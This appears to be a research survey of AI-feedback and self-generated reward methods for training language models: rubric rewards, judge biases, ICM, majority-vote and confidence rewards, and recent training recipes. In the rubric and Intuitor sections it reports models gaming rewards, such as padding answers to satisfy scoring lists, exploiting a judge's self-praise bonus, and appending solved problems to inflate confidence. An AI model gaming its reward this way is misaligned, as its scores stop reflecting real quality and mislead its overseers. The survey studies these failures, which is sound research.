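The model's judging improved much less from its own feedback than from grading examples selected to match human rankings. Before training on these examples, its rankings matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of training on its own grades raised it to 81.7%.

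The gains hardly extended to mathematics and logical reasoning. Between the first and third versions, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a test of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it has already learned. The average answer more than doubled in length, which may have led GPT-4 to rate the later versions higher. In a small blind test, the researchers ranked the versions in the same order as GPT-4 had.

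Yuan and colleagues stopped after three rounds and expected the improvement to level off eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes this kind of limit to a judge that stops improving. It describes a later method, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading and trains on the result, with a correction for length. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution, but neither method gives the model a new source of facts.

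The wording of the instructions can matter more than the training. Yuan and colleagues told the model to add a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. With another five-point scale, which described each grade as a whole, the same model's agreement with human rankings dropped from 65.1% to 26.6%.

### A scoring list for each question

Developers now often write separate instructions for each question, in the form of a scoring list, or rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train a model on medicine and science. Each list had several items, and a judge could mark each item as met or not met. The simplest reward is:

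reward = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items)

Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed mistake has a weight of 0.9.

One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The reference answer is a single sentence that names ethanol. From this, a model wrote a grading list with two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one mistake to avoid, for a total weight of 5.3. The reference answer would earn 36%, for naming the right solvent and avoiding the mistake. An answer that named the wrong solvent but met the other six items would earn 81%. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the list gives credit for explaining how immulcifiers work.

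The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10, which generally worked better than adding up the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the main experiments, OpenAI's models wrote the lists for about 40,000 questions, working from reference answers.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues tested how much it matters who writes the lists. They used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with scoring lists written by doctors, and trained on about 3,500 conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

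| Method of training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade, with no list | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| List that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| List that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| List that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

When a model was given a reference answer, it wrote lists about as useful as the doctors'. When it had no reference answer, its lists were hardly more useful than giving the judge the reference answer directly. The doctors' expertise therefore mattered, but they could supply it as either an answer or a list.

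Models trained this way have an advantage on HealthBench because HealthBench also uses scoring lists, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and the test answers. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't need such a judge, models trained with lists scored up to 7% higher than models trained on plain grades, compared with up to 31% higher on HealthBench.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes projects that use checkers for questions with definite answers and lists for open-ended ones, and reports that this combination outperformed either method alone. Developers can also use lists to penalise bad reasoning in a solution that happens to reach the right answer.

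### Where the human judgement goes

A model can be a useful judge without RLHF. Bai and colleagues mostly used a pretrained model to compare answers for harmfulness, and Lee and colleagues used judges trained to follow instructions without reinforcement learning. But many later projects use commercial chat models as judges, so they depend indirectly on the human comparisons usually used to train those models.

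Even a judge model trained without RLHF learned its standards from human writing. One of Bai and colleagues' principles asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The principle doesn't specify what such a person would say about wifi passwords or racism, but the model can apply it because it was trained on a great deal of writing about how such people talk. This is how 16 principles could produce 182,831 comparisons, an average of more than 11,000 each.

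Human judgement is easier to scrutinise when it is written as rules than when it is expressed through labels. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, but nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what they reward in total. The drawback is that rule writers have to anticipate problems, whereas a labeller sees the actual answer and can reject it for a reason nobody had thought of.

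AI feedback also doesn't bring a model any closer to a grounded reward. A judge model grades a treatment plan without data on what happens to the patient, so its grade is a prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense. If the medical literature is wrong about a drug, the judge will probably reward the same error.

### Satisfying the list with worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher scores meant better answers. They trained models with either a weak judge, again GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same scoring lists.

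At each stage of training, the researchers counted how many of the items the judge had newly started to credit were rejected by all three leading models. The rejected share of the medical items rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the weak judge's scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with reward models.

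A better judge solved only part of the problem. When the three leading models used the lists, they chose the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge over the original's on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the same answers without the lists, they chose the original's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

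The lists probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to whether an answer included something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to whether it was correct or left something out. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether different lists would prevent the decline, and no human readers decided which verdict was right. But the result makes a higher HealthBench score less convincing as evidence that a model gives better medical advice.

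Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model being trained learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments. Training with the ordinary judge raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Models tended to start exploiting a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded was already common in good answers. The planted bonus was as large as the score that counted as a success, so these results don't show how much harm a judge's ordinary biases do.

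Developers have several ways to make lists harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes items at each training step so the model can't rely on the same ones. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a model might exploit a list and repairs the list before training starts. This can add a warning that nobody wrote, which random removal can't do, but only if the simulation exposes the problem and the judge recognises it.

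Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training. They measured how much more probable good answers were when the model had the list in its prompt than when it didn't. This gap narrowed as the model learned to follow the list. It was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models rated the answers highest, so a developer could stop when the gap was smallest without paying for a panel.

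### Position, length and family resemblance

Judging models have biases even when nobody introduces them deliberately. Lee and colleagues gave their judging models each pair of summaries twice, in opposite orders. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the smallest nearly always chose the second. Averaging the two judgments largely cancels this bias but takes twice as much computation.

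Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may really be better. Lee and colleagues estimated what people would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, but they acknowledge that the estimate is imperfect. A preference for longer answers can build up during training, as may have happened over Yuan and colleagues' three rounds.

Many judges also favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using software tests and instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. They took only the items that an answer had failed and counted how often a judge marked them as passed. On the software tests, most judges made this mistake more often for their own answers than for those of unrelated models. GPT-5 made it 20 times as often, although the mistake was rare,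 since GPT-5 judged 97% of the items correctly overall.

On HealthBench, judges' bias towards their own answers shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias was much worse when judges compared two answers side by side than when they checked answers against a list of criteria. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Not every judge favours itself. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own medical answers, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found a bias towards related models in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones.

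In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the judges' bias. The rest seems to come from the answers themselves, perhaps because their style or reasoning resembles the judges' own.

This bias works differently in training than in a ranking of models. GRPO compares answers from the same model, so any bonus they all receive cancels out. But if some answers sound more like the judge than others, training will favour those and gradually move the model towards the judge's style.

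### Mistakes that both models make

A judge with a different style may still share the knowledge gaps of the model it trains. Suppose the judge and the model each answer 90% of questions correctly, and the judge overlooks a mistake only when it would have made one itself. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and the judge misses a tenth of the model's mistakes. If half of each one's mistakes are on the same questions, both are wrong on 5%, and the judge misses half of the model's mistakes.

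Researchers can measure this overlap with a score called error consistency:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models agree, in this sense, when both are right or both are wrong. The models in the example would agree 82% of the time by chance, but because they share half their mistakes they agree 90% of the time, which gives a score of 0.44. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement.

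In one study, nine models judged answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

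A developer can reduce the problem by choosing a judge that makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that when a smaller model labelled a larger model's training data, the larger model gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so such a judge may become harder to find.

Mahmoud and colleagues' judges also shared weaknesses. The weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit to answers that met only part of an item, merely implied a claim, or were only roughly on topic. The researchers counted a mistake only when all three leading models spotted it, and they acknowledge that these models may miss some of the same mistakes as the judges.

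## Rewards from a model's own agreement and confidence

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it trains will often miss them. Even so, some methods remove the separate judge and use intrinsic rewards, which come from the model itself, so training needs no human comparisons, answer keys or scoring lists. These methods assume that an answer is more likely to be right when it agrees with the model's other answers or when the model gives it high probability.

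### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses a base model to label its own training data. Suppose a developer has 2,000 claims and wants to know which are true. ICM searches for a set of labels that lets the base model predict each label from all the others, and that contains few contradictions. The score for a set of labels is:

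α × (sum of log P(label | the other claims and their labels)) − (number of contradictions)

To find each probability, a program puts the other labelled claims in the model's prompt and measures how likely the model is to continue with "True" or "False". The number α sets how much weight predictability gets. The researchers started with an α of 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

One of their examples has four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. The model learned from text what "harmless" means, so if the honesty claim is labelled true, it will give a high probability to the claim about correct code being true as well. If each label then has a probability of 90%, the logarithms of the four probabilities add up to −0.42. If the labels instead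 marked honesty and hacking the tests as more harmless, each might have a probability of only 40%, for a total of −3.67.

The rule against contradictions prevents ICM from scoring well by labelling every claim true, which makes each label very easy to predict from the others. When the researchers removed the rule, ICM almost always did this on one dataset.

Two thousand claims have too many possible sets of labels for ICM to try them all, so it starts with eight random labels and builds from there. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a bad start. A change that lowers the score by five points has a 61% chance of being kept at the beginning and about 2% after 1,000 steps. Even when all eight starting labels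 were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

### How good the labels are

The researchers trained Llama models on ICM's labels and compared them with the same models trained on other labels. The table shows accuracy on test questions.

| Task | ICM's labels | Labels from people or an answer key | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
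| TruthfulQA: is this claim true or a misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

On Alpaca, ICM did better than training on human labels, but people also decided the correct answers in the test. Each training label came from one person, while each test answer was the majority verdict of four. ICM therefore predicted a group's verdict better than training on individuals' choices did. This is plausible, since one person's choices contain more random mistakes than a group's.

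In another task, the model had to work out which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, roughly the same as training on the true labels, while people reached 60%. A model can evidently have an ability that its labellers lack, and a developer can elicit it without their labels.

ICM can find only distinctions that are already salient to the model. The researchers showed this by inventing a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, then asking the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. The model's idea of a good poem may have been reasonable, but nothing in the poems or the question revealed this person's taste. An instruction to prefer poems about the sun would have revealed it, and a few labelled pairs might have, but both require somebody to express the preference.

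### A Claude assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, also used a faster version of ICM to train a chat assistant. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

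The two assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

But a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, not a person, scored the assistants' answers. Developers usually train such models at least partly on human comparisons. If Anthropic did so here, the scores still depended on human judgement, and the experiment shows that ICM can meet that standard without new human labels. Testing with a different reward model from the one used in training gives some protection against over-optimisation, but two reward models from the same family may share weaknesses. For mathematics and code, answer keys and software tests would have been more convincing.

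The researchers also tested the reward models directly, on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The ICM version picked the better answer 79% of the time, and the version trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. The human labels helped most on two difficult sets of questions, where the model trained on them reached 66% while most of the others scored close to chance. But a reward model trained on only 512 human labels did worse than one trained using ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than even 5,000 human labels.

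In their LessWrong announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues write that ICM offers only limited control over how the resulting model behaves. They therefore suggest combining it with a constitution. People would still write the principles, the model would label which answers follow them, and people would check that it had understood the principles as intended.

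### Simpler methods do almost as well

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of ICM matter. They measured the performance gap between a base model with no examples in its prompt and one with many correctly labelled examples. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, so these examples must help mainly by showing the model what kind of task it is doing.

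The researchers then used the model's answers from one round as examples for the next, and removed contradictions after each round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap without ICM's compute-intensive search. Fabien Roger worked on both ICM and this follow-up, which showed that ICM's central idea, labels that predict one another, may contribute less than it first seemed to.

The comparison with true labels also depends on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, true labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly either didn't improve or fell to near-chance accuracy. They suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, and that it can't learn this from its own labels. They did not test ICM itself at this size.

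They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. ICM's rule for deciding whether two labels contradicted each other used the true labels. For example, the dataset has several wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, including London, Rome and Moscow. The rule required all of these to have the same label, so if the model labelled one false, it got the others right automatically. The 90.9% therefore partly reflects information from the true labels.

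Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. A developer with ground-truth labels could stop at the peak, but ICM is meant for cases where nobody has them.

### When truth isn't the most obvious pattern

Many of the same researchers then tested unsupervised methods under harder conditions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that standard datasets make these methods look too good. In these datasets, truth is usually the most obvious difference between the claims, about half of the claims are true, and every claim has a definite answer. A developer who needs help with questions that people can't judge may have none of these advantages.

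They tested prompting methods and linear probes, which look for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates true claims from false ones. Some probes were trained without labels, and others were trained on easy labelled examples in the hope that they would also work on harder questions.

The researchers tested whether another pattern could distract the methods. They gave the model two solutions to a mathematics problem and added that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The professor's opinion probably lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model than punctuation is.

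The results were worse for political statements. When the researchers asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When they asked which comments on a news site were sexually explicit, most methods identified toxic comments at least about as well as sexually explicit ones. In both cases, the methods tended to find a more obvious concept than the one named in the prompt.

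Labels that follow political leaning or popular belief, including popular misconceptions, can be just as consistent as labels that follow the truth. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use consistency to learn what a model "really believes".

Canavan and colleagues next changed the balance of the training examples, because a developer who wants to catch malicious code, for instance, will mostly have harmless code to learn from. The team used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and measured how often a method rated a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing would give 50%. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded 75%. A probe trained on easy labelled examples reached 87% with a large model but only 67% with a small one.

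An imbalance between right and wrong training solutions wasn't always harmful. On mathematics problems, two kinds of probe did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, but they did much worse when every solution was right.

The last challenge was questions with no correct answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in between. They measured this with:

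relative confidence = (half the variance of the mathematics scores) / (variance of all the scores)

Mathematics and opinions count equally in the denominator. The result is 100% if every opinion gets the same score, equal to the average for mathematics, and 50% if the scores are equally spread out for both kinds of claim. Some methods separated right solutions from wrong ones well, but none reached 60%, because their scores were about as spread out for political opinions as for arithmetic.

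Two approaches in the paper seemed promising: combining many probes, in case one had found the right concept, and combining unsupervised methods with easy labelled examples. Each sometimes helped. For example, ensembles of one kind of probe were the only methods whose answers to factual questions didn't follow political leaning. But neither approach worked reliably across the challenges.

Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM itself but fed the model's answers back as examples, which takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They also didn't test any methods that fine-tune the model, and they acknowledge that mixing mathematics with political opinions isn't very realistic. ICM could be more robust, but the sun poems show that ICM also depends on which concept is most obvious to the model.

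Canavan and colleagues worry most that developers could miss such failures. A developer can test an unsupervised method on school mathematics because the answers are known. If the developer then uses the method to detect illegal behaviour that people wouldn't notice, they may have no answers to check it against, and so no way to tell that it has found the wrong pattern.

### Majority votes as an answer key

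ICM produces labels before training starts, while other methods compute a new reward each time the model answers a question. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated its most common answer as correct. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched and 0 otherwise. *TTRL* then used these rewards to train the model with GRPO, as it could have done with rewards from a real answer key.

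They trained the models on the test questions without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, nearly as high as after training on the true answers. Random rewards also improved this model, so results from Qwen models can be misleading here, but Llama-3.1-8B improved too, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The method helped less with harder questions. When the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

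The method worked on the AIME even though the most common answer was initially right for only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues explain that most of the rewards were still correct, including 92% of them at the start. If the most common answer is wrong and makes up 16% of the attempts, while the right answer makes up 5%, the other 79% are wrong answers that earn 0, just as they would with a real answer key.

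That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the only answers rewarded in the example are wrong. Training therefore makes them more probable and the right answer less probable. The model can't learn the solution to that question from its own vote, so any improvement would have to come from elsewhere, such as better habits learned on questions where the vote was right.

### Confidence as a reward

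Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, don't even compare answers. (They are a different group from the one behind Absolute Zero.) Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model for being confident about each token it writes. The measure is called self-certainty:

self-certainty = the average, over all tokens written, of −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p)

V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, p is the probability that a given token comes next, and the sum runs over all V tokens. With a four-token vocabulary, equal probabilities would give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would give 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would give 2.08. Self-certainty is calculated without checking whether the answer is correct.

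The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards:

| Reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | MATH-500 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding confidence did almost as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and much better in programming. The model began to reason in words before writing code, which may explain the programming result. Some of the benefit came simply from stopping incoherent output. Before training, a smaller Qwen model scored 0.2% on GSM8K because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Afterwards it scored 71.1%. Intuitor can't have taught it that much arithmetic, so most of the gain came from making its responses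 coherent.

A model can learn to look confident without being right. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the base model to measure confidence, the model being trained learned after about 100 steps to end its answer with a second problem it had already solved. This raised its average confidence while its accuracy collapsed. The model didn't learn this trick when its current version measured confidence instead. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that Intuitor's accuracy could still deteriorate late in training as confidence kept rising. In one example, self-certainty rose from 93.7 to 101.6, and the model checked its work repeatedly but got the answer wrong.

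### Questions that the model writes for itself

R-Zero, a 2025 method from Huang and colleagues, also does without human-written questions. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes problems, and another, the Solver, is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. He and colleagues explain that the Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver is about 50% confident, and that it is penalized for repeating itself.

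This keeps the problems difficult, but the Solver's majority answer is more likely to be wrong on difficult problems. In *Absolute Zero*, by contrast, Python supplies the correct output. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero "ungrounded" for this reason. It proposes a version that shows the Challenger a small set of human examples and trains the Solver on a mix of human and generated problems.

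### Why the gains run out

He and colleagues, some of whom had also developed TTRL, argue that all these intrinsic rewards do the same thing. They sharpen the model, which means that they concentrate its probability on answers it already favoured. For majority voting, the penalised objective from RLHF shows how. If the most common answer has probability p, the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty gives it a new probability of:

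p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other answers 20% of the time. With β at 1, the wrong answer rises to 69% and the right answer falls to 20%. A second round starting from this result brings them to 86% and 9%, and a third to 94% and 4%. A checker that rewarded the right answer would instead have raised it from 35% to 59% in the first round.

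When the most common answer is right, the same arithmetic would raise a model's accuracy from 45% to 86% in two rounds. Intrinsic rewards therefore work well when the model's most common answer is usually correct. In real training each round moves the probabilities only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that they still converge on the answer that was most common at the start, as long as it stays the most common and each round makes it more probable.

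A strong penalty for moving away from the original model could stop this. In the example, the wrong answer would then stay at 69% however long training lasted. But a penalty that strong would also limit improvement on questions the model gets right. He and colleagues tried a much weaker penalty, with β at 0.005, and it delayed the decline by only about 40 steps.

They tested the theory on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five intrinsic rewards and varied four training settings, and the model eventually got worse under almost every combination. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

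The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it had started with, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

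### More than sharpening?

One result in the same paper doesn't easily fit this explanation. If a model only learned its own most frequent answers, its accuracy after training should not exceed the accuracy of its majority vote before training. On a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer over 1,024 attempts was right 50.8% of the time. After training with majority votes, a single attempt was right 68.1% of the time, and He and colleagues conclude that the method does help the model solve more problems.

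The proof assumes that each question's most common answer never changes, but training on one question can change the answers to others. In another experiment, the researchers chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet the model improved on two other sets of competition problems. It may have learned general habits, such as how to present an answer, that made its majority answer right more often on those sets. If so, training brought out existing ability more than it taught new mathematics, but it did not just sharpen each answer separately.

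The small number of problems also mattered. Training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause a collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. With few problems, the model can memorise the answers it already gives most often without changing much else. Majority voting may therefore be safe for adapting a model to a small set of questions, as Zuo and colleagues did, but not for replacing a large answer key.

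### Which models collapse

The starting model largely determines how long the gains last. A base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Another Qwen2.5 model of that size, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, was still receiving mostly correct rewards at the end of training. A larger model wasn't necessarily more stable, since a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters stayed stable longer than one with 4 billion.

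He and colleagues turned this into a test by counting how many training steps a model lasted before fewer than 1% of its rewards were correct. By then, nearly all of the model's answers are wrong but still earn the reward. Among seven models, those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training with correct answers. The test needed no answer key and used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models with correct answers. Intrinsic rewards may therefore be useful for choosing which model to train, even when training on them works poorly.

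### Checking an answer instead of counting votes

Researchers have proposed many ways to make majority votes more reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to use all the answers, because a vote discards everything except the winner. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards only answers with strong agreement and also teaches the model which answers to avoid. This should help when the model is unsure, but not when most of its answers contain the same mistake. As of November, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still reported that there was no formal account of when such votes can be trusted.

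Adding information from outside the model addresses the problem more directly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can gain votes over repeated rounds, and uses a tool to check answers so that a correct one can overtake it. This method reintroduces an external check on correctness, at least for answers that a tool can verify.

He et al. suggest that a model might check its own answers if checking is easier than solving. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9 takes some searching, but it is easy to confirm that 3 × 5 + 9 works. The model wrote a solution and was then prompted separately to check it against each rule. Its verdict became the reward.

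Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking, and the share of correct rewards fell. That share then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the model's true success rate kept rising and ended well above that of a model trained with a confidence reward. With an instruction-tuned model, accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that self-checking avoids the usual rise and fall. The researchers compared it with one of the confidence rewards that had led to repetition, but not with majority voting, which had lasted longer. Countdown also suits self-checking unusually well, because a simple program can check every solution perfectly. A model checking a medical answer has no such procedure and may repeat the mistake it made when writing the answer. Even on Countdown, the base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts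 tested. The instruction-tuned model learned with both, but it had already gone through Qwen's own post-training.

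## Where human judgement remains in current training recipes

Most experiments on rewards test one kind at a time, but a developer building a product can combine several. The best-documented models of 2025 and 2026 learned from checkers, judging models and other models' answers. Some, but not all, also learned from new human comparisons.

### What DeepSeek added to R1-Zero

R1-Zero did very well on competition problems after training with checkers alone, but its reasoning was hard to read and it followed instructions poorly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek started again from the same base model and trained it in four stages:

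1. The model imitated a few thousand solutions written in a conversational style.
2. It learned from checkers, as R1-Zero had, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. DeepSeek had this model write many answers, kept the best and added examples of other work, such as writing. The model then imitated the whole set, about 800,000 examples.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered every kind of request and added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

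People helped write the first set of examples by putting some of R1-Zero's reasoning into more natural language. The helpfulness reward, however, came from AI feedback. DeepSeek had its earlier chat model, V3, judge each pair of answers four times in varying order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The paper still presents this stage as aligning the model with human preferences.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* points out that DeepSeek added preference rewards only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning reliable. It used them for only the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit the reward models. R1-Zero had trained against checkers for more than 10,000 steps.

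### Preferences without a judge

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in November 2025 along with its training data, so outsiders can trace where each example came from. Ai2 first trained the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, to imitate solutions generated by other models, including DeepSeek-R1. It then applied direct preference optimisation, which normally uses human comparisons. For each prompt, Ai2 took one reply from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and labelled the larger model's reply as the winner without anyone comparing the two.

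The larger model will sometimes write the worse reply, but this matters less if its replies are usually much better. The method can't teach a preference unless the two Qwen models already differ on it. In the last stage, Olmo 3 Think learned from checkers for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and from a judging model for open-ended chat.

Ai2 also trained a version with 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Since Ai2 knew what was in the pretraining data, it could choose training problems that didn't overlap with the tests. Random rewards, which had greatly improved one Qwen model's mathematics scores, didn't help Olmo. The gains from correct rewards are therefore less likely to come from recalling leaked answers.

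RL-Zero skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers after pretraining, but it had already done some of the same imitation during pretraining. Ai2 had included worked reasoning and replies to instructions, much of it written by other models, in the last part of pretraining.

### Fewer human labels for the judge

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, presents learning through interaction as a way beyond "the limitation of static human-generated data". But according to a summary of the paper, Moonshot first used public and in-house data on human preferences to train the model to judge answers. The model then compared pairs of its own answers using several scoring lists, some of them annotated by people.

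Moonshot kept training the judge on tasks with checkable results while the model was learning. This partly ties the judge's standards to correct answers and helps it keep up as the model improves. It is less clear how much practice at recognising correct programs helps the judge recognise a tactful letter.

DeepSeek went further with its 2026 series, V4. According to *DeepSeek V4*, the company dropped the usual reward models, which need extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to check, it wrote scoring lists and had the language model reason about each answer before judging it against them. It used reinforcement learning to train the same model both to write answers and to judge them. The paper reports better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

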